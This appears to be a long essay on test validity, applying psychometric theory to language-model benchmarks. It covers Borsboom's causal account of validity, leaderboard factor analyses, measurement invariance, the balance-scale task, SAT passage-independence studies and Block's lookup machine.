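They argued first that a cause has to vary along with its effect. In the standard statistical models, a person's intelligence is a constant, so nothing within the person varies with the answers. They thought that saying Einstein would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent only compares him with other people. Saying that he would have failed with the intelligence of a fruit fly expresses what we know about how humans differ from fruit flies, and we learn nothing from it about how Einstein's mind worked.

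If Einstein had worn platform shoes, he could have reached a higher shelf, and so could a taller person standing in his place. Making Einstein taller has the same effect as replacing him with a taller person, so a single dimension describes both. Borsboom and colleagues thought that psychologists had not shown that the same is true of intelligence.

They also described how Einstein might continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He sees the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries several rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. This account includes perception, memory and insight, but not general intelligence.

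Group statistics alone can't show what happens within individuals. Peter Molenaar and colleagues simulated people whose answers over time followed different models, with one latent variable for some people, two for others, and so on. When they compared the simulated people at a single moment, a model with only one or two latent variables fitted the data very well, even when it was wrong for most of the individuals.

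Borsboom and colleagues therefore distinguished three kinds of attribute. An attribute is locally homogeneous if people vary over time along the same dimension on which they differ from one another, as may be true of mood. An attribute is locally heterogeneous if different people's variation over time needs different models. Distress, for example, might be a single dimension for one person and several for another. An attribute is locally irrelevant if it explains differences between people but hardly varies within anyone, as with a very stable personality trait.

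The philosopher Naftali Weinberger disputed this in 2015. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) sets out Weinberger's argument and replies to it. Weinberger relied on Judea Pearl's theory of causation, in which a causal claim describes what would happen if someone intervened to set a variable to a given value. He argued that a cause in a population must be a cause in at least one part of it, and ultimately in at least one person. If intelligence causes differences in IQ scores, then changing John's intelligence should change John's score. Only locally homogeneous attributes would meet this requirement.

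Borsboom replied that a position on a latent variable is relative to other people. If John's general intelligence is one standard deviation above the average, this means only that about 84% of people are below him. An intervention could move him to the average either by making him less intelligent or by raising everyone else by one standard deviation. Similarly, Vincenzo Nibali could have lost the 2014 Tour de France because he cycled more slowly or because someone else cycled faster.

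The reply shows that one can consistently describe a cause that exists only in the differences between people. But Borsboom notes that this works only if John's test score is relative too. When everyone else improves, John's rank falls, but he still gets 40 items right. Borsboom also admits that he finds this interpretation neither desirable nor plausible. People who look for genes for intelligence, or study whether a drug relieves depression, want to know what happens inside people. Weinberger's conclusion therefore better describes what most researchers mean, even if his argument is incomplete.

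The same distinction applies to claims about benchmark scores. Unlike a score of 68%, a model's place on a leaderboard depends on the other models, so a model can fall from second to tenth without changing. If a developer says that further training raised a model's score by improving its reasoning, the claim is about a change within one model. Differences between models can suggest that the claim is true, but they can't establish it.

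Researchers can investigate some of this more easily with models than with people. Suppose respondents at a certain level of skill have a 0.7 chance of solving an item. This could mean that each of them would solve it on 70% of attempts, or that 70% of them always solve it and the rest never do. Borsboom and colleagues thought it was impossible to tell the two apart in people, because doing so would require erasing their memories between attempts. A model can attempt the same item a thousand times with no memory of earlier attempts, so a researcher can count how often it succeeds.

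### Leaderboards and the size of models

Models on a leaderboard differ in many ways. One of the most important is size, usually expressed as the number of parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Size could be a common cause of scores on unrelated tasks, as could computing power, which tends to rise with size.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark with items that range from parsing logical formulas to detecting sarcasm. The scores came from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. The correlation between tasks averaged .64, and ranged from .11 for the least similar pair to .93 for two tasks that both involve recalling the attributes of objects in a list.

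Kearns first fitted an ordinary factor analysis with five latent variables. One of them accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. This variable rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and that logarithm accounted for 47% of the variable's variance. When Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could predict, the average correlation between tasks fell from .64 to .48.

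Kearns then built a model in which size affects several capabilities, and the capabilities affect the scores. The model also allowed scores to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as a capability grows. The dominant factor disappeared, and the two largest remaining factors accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variance. He concluded that the general ability other researchers had reported in language models is best explained as a stand-in for size.

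Kearns's results support a weaker conclusion. Another version of his analysis used the same curved relationship but left out size, and its two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%. The change in the shape of the relationship therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, whether or not the analysis included size. Size also accounted for less than half of the variance in that factor, and the tasks were still moderately correlated after Kearns removed the effect of size. Some of what remains may reflect the amount and quality of training data, which the number of parameters does not capture.

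Even if a factor correlated perfectly with size, size could be improving either a general reasoning ability or nineteen separate skills, and Kearns does not claim that his data show which. If size improves a general reasoning ability, the scores could be valid for reasoning, and size would be one reason models differ in it.

The difference matters when someone changes a model without changing its size. Suppose that small, medium and large models score 40%, 60% and 80% on trivia, and 30%, 50% and 70% on arithmetic. Across the three, the trivia score predicts the arithmetic score perfectly. A developer then trains the medium model further on arithmetic, which raises its arithmetic score to 70% and leaves its trivia score at 60%. Anyone who used trivia as a measure of arithmetic would still expect the model to score 50% on arithmetic.

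Eronen gives the general reason why such a correlation is not enough. If a third factor causes both the attribute and the score, the score stops tracking the attribute when something else changes the attribute. That will happen often with language models, because developers keep finding ways to improve small models on particular tasks.

A better test of an effect within models would follow one model through its training. Developers save copies of a model at many points along the way, and researchers could give each copy the same tasks and check whether the scores rise together in the pattern they found across different models. But the amount of training would be a common cause of all the scores, so researchers would still have to experiment on single skills or on the parts of the model that produce them.

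### Carrying human tests over to models

Many developers report how their models do on tests for people, such as the SAT and the bar exam. Sühr and colleagues object to this because the makers of such a test choose its items and interpret its scores using data from a particular group of people. A personality questionnaire for English-speaking adults may not be valid for a language model, just as the SAT would not be valid for young children. The items might relate to the attribute differently in models, or models might not have the attribute.

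The standard check is for measurement invariance, which Sühr and colleagues define as William Meredith did in 1993. It requires that a person and a model with the same level of the attribute have the same chance of getting any given score. This is the condition for an unbiased item in Borsboom's discussion of bias, applied to people and models.

Invariance can also fail between two models. On the leaked items in the earlier example, a model with p = 0.5 that recalls nothing has a 0.5 chance of getting an item right. A model with the same p that recalls 90% of them has a chance of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The two models' scores therefore do not mean the same thing, even though their skill is equal. Sühr and colleagues argue more generally that nobody can assume invariance between models trained on different data and to different degrees.

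Researchers often test a weaker condition called metric invariance, which requires each item to have the same loading in every group. An item's loading is the strength of the attribute's effect on the answer. Sühr and colleagues give an example from a 60-item personality questionnaire, in which one item asks people whether they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, this item had a loading of .60 on open-mindedness, so open-mindedness accounted for 36% of the variance in the answers. They also gave the questionnaire to a 2023 version of GPT-4 a hundred times, using a setting that adds randomness to its answers. The item's loading on open-mindedness was then .25, or about 6% of the variance, and its loadings on the other four traits were all below .3.

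Sühr and colleagues conclude that the item cannot measure the personality of language models. But their comparison mixes the two kinds of variation that Borsboom and colleagues distinguished, which weakens it. The human loading comes from differences between 470 people, while the GPT-4 loading comes from differences between repeated runs of one model with fixed parameters. If one person answered the questionnaire a hundred times in an afternoon, the small differences between attempts might also fail to show the usual five traits, even though the questionnaire measures differences between people well. GPT-4 also gave the same answer to 18 items in every run, so the researchers had to leave those items out.

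They acknowledge that treating one model as a population is open to dispute. The alternative is to treat each model as an individual and compare many of them, but then researchers have to decide which models make up the population. The OpenLLM Leaderboard listed about 4,500, but many are versions of the same few original models, so a sample of them would contain far fewer independent individuals than models. New models also appear so quickly that a sample may be out of date before researchers finish analysing it.

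Sühr and colleagues use the 2004 definition of validity and treat invariance as necessary for valid comparisons between populations. A set of word problems could be valid for arithmetic skill among people and among models but still be unsuitable for comparing the two. For example, if every model lost ten points because it wrote some correct answers in the wrong format, the scores would rank the models correctly but make them all look less skilled than people who are equally good at arithmetic.

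Sühr and colleagues say that if invariance fails, it does not matter whether the item works badly for models or the trait doesn't exist in them, since nobody should use the item in either case. That is reasonable advice for someone choosing a test today. On the causal account, though, the difference matters, because a better item might measure a trait that exists in models, but no item will measure one that doesn't.

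Finding invariance would not show that a trait causes a model's answers either. Language models learn from a great deal of human writing, in which people who describe themselves as inventive probably also tend to describe themselves as curious. A model could reproduce that pattern, and so give answers with the same loadings as people's, without having any such trait. To find out whether it had done so, researchers would have to study how the model arrives at its answers.

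## Explaining how answers are produced

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden wanted validation to provide a theory of response behaviour, an account of how different levels of the attribute lead to different answers. A description of how people solve the items is not enough. In a dictated spelling test, everyone hears a word and writes it down, but this does not explain why some people spell more words correctly than others. Psychologists seldom have a theory that explains such differences, but Borsboom and his co-authors found a good example of one in a test of how children reason about a balance scale.

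### The balance scale test

In the test, a child sees pictures of a beam resting on a central support. Pegs stand at equal distances along both arms, and each arm has a pile of equally heavy weights on one of its pegs. A pin holds the beam still. The child has to say whether the beam will tip left, tip right or stay level when someone removes the pin. The correct method is to multiply the number of weights on each side by their distance from the centre and compare the two results.

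Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget described the stages of children's performance on this task in 1958, and the psychologist Robert Siegler later proposed a rule for each of four stages. Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser (2007) explain the rules in *Rule transition on the balance scale task*. In stage 1, children compare only the number of weights, and expect the beam to stay level if the numbers are equal. In stage 2, they also compare the distances, but only when the numbers are equal. In stage 3, they always consider both but don't know how to combine them, so they guess when one side has more weights and the other has the greater distance. In stage 4, they multiply the number of weights by the distance on each side and compare the results.

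The table gives the answers these rules predict for five items.

| Left side | Right side | Weight × distance | What the beam does | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weights at distance 2 | 2 weights at distance 2 | 6 against 4 | tips left | left | left | left | left |
| 2 weights at distance 1 | 2 weights at distance 2 | 2 against 4 | tips right | level | right | right | right |
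| 4 weights at distance 2 | 2 weights at distance 3 | 8 against 6 | tips left | left | left | guess | left |
| 5 weights at distance 1 | 2 weights at distance 3 | 5 against 6 | tips right | left | left | guess | right |
| 4 weights at distance 1 | 2 weights at distance 2 | 4 against 4 | stays level | left | left | guess | level |

On the item with 4 weights at distance 2 against 2 weights at distance 3, children in the first two stages answer correctly just by counting weights. Children in stage 3 understand more about balances, but they see that weight favours one side and distance the other, so they guess and have one chance in three of being correct. The predicted success rates for the four stages are 100%, 100%, 33% and 100%.

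The theory predicts the drop in stage 3, and few rival explanations would, so finding the drop is good evidence for the theory. A tester who assumed, as is usual, that the chance of a correct answer rises with the attribute might instead discard this item as faulty.

Total scores would hide much of this. Suppose a test has five items of each kind in the table, or 25 in all. A child in stage 1 gets 10 correct, and a child in stage 2 gets 15. A child in stage 3 gets the 10 items without a conflict and, on average, a third of the other 15, for an average total of 15 as well. So we can distinguish stage 2 from stage 3 by the pattern of answers but not by the total score.

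The theory also avoids a problem that Borsboom found with general intelligence, which may describe how people differ without describing anything that happens within one person. In the theory, each child follows a rule, and a child who moves from stage 1 to stage 2 should start answering like other children in stage 2.

### Testing the predicted answers

Siegler assigned children to a rule if enough of their answers matched it, but his cut-off for "enough" was arbitrary. Brenda Jansen and Han van der Maas instead used latent class analysis, in which the latent variable is a set of groups rather than a scale. The probability of a pattern of answers r₁, …, rₙ is

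P(r₁, …, rₙ) = Σ P(c) × P(r₁ | c) × … × P(rₙ | c),

where P(c) is the share of children in group c and the sum runs over all the groups. The earlier example of strong and weak respondents was a model of this kind with two groups.

Suppose the four stages are equally common, and children who follow a definite rule depart from it on one item in ten. A child answers the second and third items in the table correctly and the fourth wrongly. The probability of this pattern is .9 × .9 × .9 = .729 in stage 2, .9 × ⅓ × ⅔ = .2 in stage 3, and .081 in each of the other two stages. The probability that the child is in stage 2 is therefore .729 / 1.091, or about 67%. In practice, researchers estimate the number of groups and the answer probabilities from the data, and then check whether the groups match the rules.

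Jansen and van der Maas applied this method to the answers of 484 seventh- and eighth-grade pupils in *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis* (1997). They found groups of children who followed rules, but some of the rules were not Siegler's. None of the groups used the correct rule, and the rules of children between stages were hard to identify. They then tested 905 people aged 5 to 19 for *The development of children's rule use on the balance scale task* (2002). People of different ages used different rules, some consistently and others not.

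One of the additional rules was to add weight and distance instead of multiplying them. This gives the correct answer for 4 weights at distance 2 against 2 at distance 3, since 6 is more than 5. But for 3 weights at distance 3 against 2 at distance 4, both sums are 6, so a child who adds will say that the beam stays level, but it tips left because the products are 9 and 8. A test needs items like this to distinguish children who add from children who multiply. Jansen and colleagues also doubt that Siegler's third rule is a proper rule, because children in that stage seem to alternate between several approaches.

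Jansen and van der Maas also analysed answers from a neural network, a much simpler relative of today's language models. Its developer and a colleague had argued that it acquired rules in sudden jumps, as children seem to. But the rule models did not fit its answers. A program can therefore appear to develop as children do without following the rules that explain children's answers.

The theory may also fit one version of a test better than another. Hofman, Visser and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the answers of 779 children to a paper test in *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* and found nine groups. Six followed clear rules, including the first, second and fourth of Siegler's, and the other three were hard to interpret. They also analysed 566 children who had played an online version with a 20-second limit, feedback and rewards. None of the four groups in the online data clearly matched Siegler's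 first, second or fourth rule. The children were more often correct when the two products were further apart, which a strict rule does not predict.

The online players were younger on average, and most had already practised the game a great deal, so the comparison cannot show that the time limit changed how they reasoned. It is still a good reason not to assume that a theory of response behaviour holds when researchers change how people take the test.

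### Extraversion questionnaires

Borsboom and his co-authors found no comparable theory for extraversion questionnaires. An item might ask people how strongly they agree that they are talkative. To answer, they might recall recent conversations, compare themselves with their friends, repeat what others have said about them, or choose the answer they find most flattering. Someone who compares themselves with their friends might give a lower answer after joining a louder group, without becoming less extraverted.

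The balance scale theory predicts which wrong answer a child will give to an item that nobody has used before. Psychologists cannot say how extraverted someone must be to choose 4 out of 5 instead of 3 on the "talkative" item, or why that level would lead to that answer. The questionnaire may still be valid on the causal account, since extraversion may well affect the answers somehow. Its scores may also agree with friends' ratings, but that would not show how extraversion affects the answers.

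### Embretson's two kinds of evidence

In 1983 Susan Embretson divided construct validity into two parts. Construct representation concerns the processes, strategies and knowledge that people use to answer the items, and it largely overlaps with Messick's substantive aspect. Nomothetic span concerns how the scores relate to other measures. The delivery-route test described earlier had good evidence of nomothetic span but none of construct representation.

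Yang and Embretson give an example of such a study in *Construct Validity and Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment*. The study uses a test of matrix items, which are grids of figures with one missing. The test taker must work out how the figures change along the rows and columns. According to the theory behind the test, people look for simple relationships first, such as a shape that stays the same, and try harder ones only if those fail. An item's memory load is the number of relationships people must try before finding the ones they need.

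Embretson designed 30 item structures and made five items from each. Across the 150 items, memory load and the number of separate elements accounted for 57.5% of the variance in difficulty. Adding details of how the figures were drawn, such as whether shapes overlapped or were distorted, raised this by only 3.6 percentage points.

The analysis used the Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer is

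P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)),

where θ is the person's ability and b the item's difficulty. Each extra relationship in the memory load raised b by about 0.2. Someone with a 50% chance of solving an item would therefore have about a 27% chance on a similar item with five more relationships to try.

Yang and Embretson infer that differences between people in working memory strongly affect their performance, but their result concerns differences between items. If everyone had the same working memory, items that demand more of it would still be harder, and people's scores might differ because some tried harder. The evidence would be stronger if people with less working memory fell further behind as the demand increased.

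They also treated the ability to find each kind of relationship as a separate skill, and assumed that people learn some of these skills before others. For a set of four items, this theory permits only eight of the 16 possible patterns of correct and wrong answers. Of 818 young adults, 88.6% produced one of the eight. But some of the items were much easier than others, and given how many people solved each one, about 82% would have produced a permitted pattern even if their answers to the four items had been unrelated. Models that allowed for slips and lucky guesses fit the full set of patterns acceptably, which is better evidence for the theory.

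### Observing people as they answer

Researchers can ask people to think aloud while they work, or interview them afterwards. College Board and HumRRO's *The Complex Thinking Required by Select SAT Items* (2020), for example, uses student interviews as evidence of the thinking required by questions on the SAT, an American college admissions test. Students can describe reasoning that their scores do not show, such as crossing out two options because they contradicted the first paragraph.

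These reports have limits. People may not notice steps they take quickly, and an explanation given afterwards may be a guess. Young children may also understand more than they can put into words, and Jansen and colleagues note that response times often reveal a strategy before children can describe it. Similar doubts apply to the reasoning that language models write out before they answer.

Response times have also exposed a fault in the balance scale theory. Children in stage 2 should answer quickly when the piles are unequal, because their rule then ignores distance. But van der Maas and Jansen found in 2003 that these children took unexpectedly long over items where weight and distance conflict. They seem to have considered the distances before going by weight. The answers alone could not have revealed this, because they fitted the original rule.

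Eye tracking can help separate strategies on matrix items. Someone who works out the missing figure will probably study the grid before looking at the options, while someone who eliminates options will keep looking back and forth between the two. But a record of where people look does not show how they use what they see. A child in stage 2, for example, might look at the distances and then disregard them.

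### Reading questions without the passage

Researchers can also remove something that respondents supposedly need and see whether they can still answer. The reading section of the SAT used to have several multiple-choice questions after each passage. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) ran two experiments with 197 college students to test how well they could answer such questions without reading the passages.

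The students did much better than chance. Those who did well without the passages tended to have higher verbal SAT scores, and the questions the students found hard tended to be the ones ordinary test takers found hard. Katz and colleagues concluded that the section substantially measures factors unrelated to reading comprehension.

Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, studied how students answer reading questions without seeing the passages. They gave questions like those planned for a revised SAT to verbally able students at eight secondary schools, then asked what strategies the students had used. Most often, the students had chosen answers that were consistent with the other questions, or had used all the questions and options to work out what the passage was about. These strategies also led to more correct answers than the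 others.

According to Education Week (1994), the study compared 350 students who had no passages with about 10,000 who had taken the revised test in a trial. On some questions, the share of correct answers differed between the groups by as much as 21 percentage points. The passages may have helped even more than this, since the students without them had strong verbal skills and might have outscored the larger group under the same conditions.

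The high correlation between scores with and without passages has more than one explanation. Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, argue that students look for a coherent theme whether or not they have the passage. They found that students without the passage guessed a larger share of the questions correctly when they saw more of them, because they could combine information from several questions. Reconstructing a passage from its questions would then require some of the same skill as reading it. This is plausible, but it would not explain success on a single question shown alone, where students would have to rely on general knowledge or clues in the options.

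*The SAT Reading Task in Question* summarises and replies to an earlier defence of the test, in which Freedle and Kostin used 46 features of the passages and 19 features of the questions to predict how hard each question was. The passage features sometimes accounted for more than half of the variance in difficulty, and the question features accounted for little. This is good evidence that the passages affect how hard the questions are, but, as with the matrix items, it does not show why some people score higher than others.

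The dispute continued after the test was revised. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* reports that students again scored well above chance without the passages, and classifies more than 60% of the questions as flawed.

Under the causal account, these tests may still have been valid. Students who read the passages did better on at least some questions, so differences in how well they understood the passages probably affected their scores. But the experiments suggest that other skills also affected the scores, and a correlation with the verbal SAT could not have separated those skills from comprehension.

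### Whether a causal definition requires an explanation

Katz and colleagues showed that students could do well without the passages before Powers and Wilson investigated how. Medical researchers also often find that a treatment works before anyone can explain why. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind found that sailors with scurvy recovered when he gave them oranges and lemons, almost two centuries before chemists identified vitamin C.

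The causal definition requires that the attribute affect the scores. If researchers increased the attribute in some randomly chosen respondents, changed nothing else about them, and found that their scores rose, they would have shown that the test is valid without knowing how the attribute produced the change. The demand for an explanation therefore follows from the definition only if researchers can't establish the effect without studying the process behind it.

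Borsboom and his co-authors come close to supplying this premise. They argue that the attribute must make a difference somewhere in the chain of events that leads to the answer. This is almost certainly true, but it does not follow that researchers must trace the chain to discover the effect. They also argue that no table of correlations can replace knowledge of the process. That is a good objection to relying on correlations, but it does not rule out experiments.

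Psychologists can rarely change one attribute by itself, so they often need to know something about how people produce their answers to tell which attribute they have changed. For example, a rise in scores after coaching does not show that reasoning affects the scores if the coaching may have improved only pupils' test-taking skills.

Jansen and colleagues' experiment with 420 children shows how a partial theory can help. The theory says that children in stage 1 ignore distance, so the researchers showed some of them a series of equal piles at increasingly unequal distances. Among children who had been using the first rule, an estimated 46% of those who saw this series used the second rule on a new test, compared with 6% of those who saw a control series without feedback. The children's answers changed as the theory predicted, but the researchers assigned whole school classes to each condition,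 so some of the difference may have come from the classes.

Other children saw the control series and also watched the beam move after each answer. Of those who had been using the first rule, only about 1% still used it afterwards, so the feedback clearly changed how they answered. But an estimated 57% moved to a pattern of answers that the researchers could not interpret, so it is unclear what those children had learned.

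These experiments support the weaker premise, but they don't show that researchers need a complete account of the process. Knowing that children in stage 1 ignore distance was enough. An account can also be too detailed to be useful. Yang and Embretson describe a tutoring program for the programming language LISP that represented problem-solving in enough detail to capture 80% of students' errors, but its diagnoses applied only to very specific situations. A validation study needs enough detail to separate the attribute from its main rivals.

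Language models are easier to experiment on than people, but researchers still have to know what they changed. If a developer trains a model on thousands of word problems and its benchmark score rises, the model may have become better at arithmetic, or it may have learned to write its answers in the format the scoring program accepts. The developer could check this by scoring the same answers by hand, without needing a full explanation of how the model does arithmetic.

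## Attributes defined by process and attributes defined by outcome

Suppose a model answers every problem in an arithmetic benchmark correctly because it has memorised the answers. On the causal account, nobody can say whether the benchmark is valid until someone names the attribute it should measure. Differences in the scores might come entirely from how many answers each model has memorised rather than how well it calculates.

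A respondent has an outcome-defined attribute if it gets certain results, however it gets them. It has a process-defined attribute only if it works in a certain way. Typing speed is outcome-defined because it depends only on how much someone types in a given time. Touch typing is process-defined because it requires finding the keys without looking. Someone who types 60 words a minute while watching the keyboard is not touch typing, but a timed test alone would not reveal this.

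### Naming the attribute

Borgstede, Buntins and Eggert argue in *Clarifying the concept of validity* that people can't meaningfully ask whether a test is valid until they have defined the attribute, and that the definition then settles the question, because any test that measures something measures what it should. For an operationalist, the test measures the attribute by definition. Fundamental measurement theory leads to the same result. If stones tip a beam scale in a consistent order, "weight" is the name for numbers that preserve that order. Similarly, if people's answers fit the Rasch model, "intelligence" means the ability to solve items of this kind.

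Borgstede and colleagues conclude that questions about validity are about language. When psychologists ask whether a test measures intelligence, they are asking whether their technical term matches the everyday word. The researchers think psychologists should stop worrying about this, just as physicists don't expect "work" in mechanics to mean what it means in "work-life balance".

The argument fits outcome-defined attributes fairly well. If arithmetic skill means solving problems like those on the test, the main question left is whether the test's problems are a fair sample. But the argument does not cover attributes defined without mentioning test results. For example, the attribute "finds the keys without looking" is clear enough without mentioning typing scores, and whether differences in it affect those scores is a question of fact.

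A benchmark developer may define "reasoning" as a high score on certain problems, but most readers will take the word to describe a process.

### Five ways of getting the answers right

Imagine five models that all get full marks on a multiple-choice version of the benchmark. One item is the problem about the baker who fills six trays with twelve rolls each and sells fifty. The options are "22 rolls", "22 trays" and "32 rolls".

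One model has stored the correct option for every item. Another has stored the problems with their answers, and recognises this one even if it is about a florist and roses instead of a baker and rolls. A third ignores the problem and picks the option that has most in common with the others, which works because the test's writers made the wrong options by changing one part of the right one.

The remaining two models calculate the answer. One uses a large collection of narrow rules, such as "if someone fills containers and sells some of the contents, multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third". The other turns any problem into an equation, in this case x + 50 = 6 × 12, and tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until it reaches the solution, 22.

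The table shows how three claims apply to these models. "Gets these items right" is defined by outcome and covers only the benchmark. "Knows this subject" is also defined by outcome, but it covers all problems of this type, including new ones. "Reasons step by step" is defined by process. Here it means that the model works out which intermediate results it needs, such as the 72 rolls, and uses them to reach the answer.

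| How the model answers | "Gets these items right" | "Knows this subject" | "Reasons step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls the answer | true | false, as it fails on new problems | false |
| Recognises a reworded item | true | false, as it fails when the numbers change | false |
| Chooses by the wording of the options | true | false, as it fails without the options | false |
| Applies narrow rules | true | true only if the rules cover the subject | doubtful, as it follows steps but doesn't work out which it needs |
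| Tries numbers in an equation | true | true | depends on whether trying numbers counts as reasoning |

Full marks are compatible with every row and leave some doubt about the second claim. A model whose rules fail on 1% of problems still has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of full marks on 100 problems drawn at random from the subject. With 500 problems, the chance falls below 1%. But more problems of the same kind would not settle the third claim, because the model that tries numbers would keep getting them right.

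The answers also depend on the subject. Recall is much of what people mean by knowledge of history, so a model that can give the date of a treaty in reply to a reworded question knows that date, even if it memorised it from a leaked test item. Storing only "item 17, option C" does not count as knowing the date.

The table describes individual models. If some models in a group score higher because they reason, then reasoning affects benchmark scores in that group, even if another model reached the same score by recall.

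### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that a system could answer every possible question perfectly without being intelligent. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, which defines intelligence by outcome. He used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not the quality that some people have more of than others, so his argument does not directly concern IQ scores.

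Block's machine holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Only finitely many strings of sentences can be typed in that time. A large team of programmers goes through them and records every conversation in which the machine's side is sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. After the user replies, the machine searches for recorded conversations that begin with those three sentences, and it continues in this way.

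The machine always gives a sensible reply, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the respondent produces it.

To answer the objection that he has simply given "intelligent" a new meaning, Block describes a man named Jones. Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. People who learn this stop treating his play as evidence of intelligence, so the ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for misleading results.

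A more practical objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block takes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation of 100 sentences then allows (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possibilities, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. If defenders of that claim add that the respondent must avoid searching so many possibilities, they concede his point by putting a condition on how it processes information.

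The larger the lookup table a benchmark would require, the more easily we can rule it out. A table of the products of all pairs of three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries, which a computer can easily store. A table for ten-digit numbers would need 8.1 × 10¹⁹ entries, which is too many to store. If a model correctly multiplies many randomly chosen pairs of ten-digit numbers, we can therefore rule out a complete lookup table without examining the model's internals. A benchmark with 1,000 published problems needs a table of only 1,000 entries, so a perfect score does little to rule one out.

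*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that Block's machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing. If so, intelligence could still be defined by outcome, provided the definition includes the right behaviour. A tester might ask about this morning's news, or keep talking for more than an hour. Block had considered both tests, and answered that an intelligent castaway would not know the news either and that no human could keep up a conversation for five hundred years.

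The reply is convincing for any lookup machine people could build, since such a machine would have gaps that a wider test could find. It is less convincing for Block's imaginary machine, whose table could in principle cover a conversation of any length a person could manage.

### Whether an outcome can cause a score

Outcome-defined attributes raise another difficulty for the causal account. If the attribute is defined as answering the benchmark's items correctly, the score is a count of the items the model got right. The attribute cannot cause the score, because they are the same thing.

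"Knows this subject" is more promising, because it includes answers to questions nobody has asked yet. Philosophers call this kind of property a disposition. *Dispositions* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006) gives the example of a glass that is disposed to shatter when struck. Shattering is the disposition's manifestation, and the glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. Similarly, a model may be able to solve a problem it never receives.

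Philosophers disagree about whether dispositions cause their manifestations. Gilbert Ryle, whom Block discusses, held that brittleness is just the fact of breaking easily, not a cause of breaking. *Three theses about dispositions* (1982) argues that a disposition has a causal basis, is distinct from that basis, and is not causally active. On this view, a vase breaks because of its atomic structure, not its fragility. A model's answers would likewise come from its stored facts, rules or methods, not from its tendency to answer correctly.

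In 2004 Borsboom and colleagues warned against treating the name for a group of test items as the common cause of the answers to those items. Suppose a developer groups some word problems under the heading "quantitative reasoning" and explains a model's success on them by its quantitative reasoning. If the phrase means only that the model solves such problems, the explanation is circular. Success on one problem also cannot explain success on another because, as Freiesleben points out, behaviours generally do not cause one another.

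Some psychometricians define attributes without assuming that they cause the answers to test items. McDonald (2003), in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, treats an attribute as a common property of the items in a domain, and holds that an infinite domain of items defines the attribute uniquely. *Toward a causal interpretation of the common factor model* argues instead for treating the latent variable as a cause of the answers, and not just a description of them, when there is good reason to expect a common cause.

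On McDonald's approach, a benchmark resembles an opinion poll. The share of all voters who support a party does not cause the answers of the 1,000 people polled, but pollsters can estimate it well if they choose those people at random. Researchers can likewise use a random sample of word problems to estimate what share of all such problems a model would solve, even if nobody knows how it solves them. This is a good reason not to demand a theory of response behaviour for every claim about a model.

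A strict causal theorist could say that such a benchmark estimates an outcome but does not measure an attribute. One could instead define the attribute as whatever in the model makes it answer correctly across the subject. An attribute defined this way can cause the scores. It may be a set of rules in one model and a general method in another, much as Borsboom and colleagues allowed that intelligence may work differently in different people.

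The second option seems better, although it explains only a little by ruling out some other causes. If a glass broke because it was fragile, breaking it probably didn't take a hammer. If a model solved a problem because it knows arithmetic, it didn't make a lucky guess or rely on a leaked answer, but we still don't know which method it used.

### Lin's charge of mechanistic substitution

In *From Prompts to Constructs* (*Annual Review of Psychology*, volume 78), Lin (2027) argues that psychological studies of language models often overlook "mechanistic substitution", where the process that generates an answer differs from the psychological process that the interpretation of the score presupposes. In his example, a model agrees with the statement "I feel anxious in social situations". A person might agree because they remember being frightened at parties, but Lin attributes the model's answer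 to the way words occur together in text.

He uses the 2004 definition of validity to argue that favourable statistics cannot show what, if anything, a score refers to in a model. He writes that human anxiety presupposes experience of time, a persistent self and a body that threats can affect, and nobody has established that current models have these. If they are part of what "anxiety" means, a model without them has no anxiety for a questionnaire to measure.

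The same objection does little to weaken the claim that a model gets sums right. A pocket calculator gets sums right even though it works in binary, unlike a person with pencil and paper. Lin's definition allows for this because it refers to the process that an interpretation presupposes, and some interpretations presuppose no process.

His description of the substitute process is less satisfactory. He contrasts psychological processes with next-token prediction, in which a model produces text by repeatedly choosing the next word or piece of a word. This does not explain how the model chooses. To continue the sentence "The baker now has", a model could recall a stored answer or multiply six by twelve and subtract fifty. Both would be next-token prediction, so calling the process next-token prediction does not establish whether the model calculated.

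Evidence about particular answers is more useful. Lin mentions a model that outscored people at recognising social blunders because it answered as if the characters were ignorant, even when a story implied that they knew. This is good evidence of a narrow rule, but only for that model on that test.

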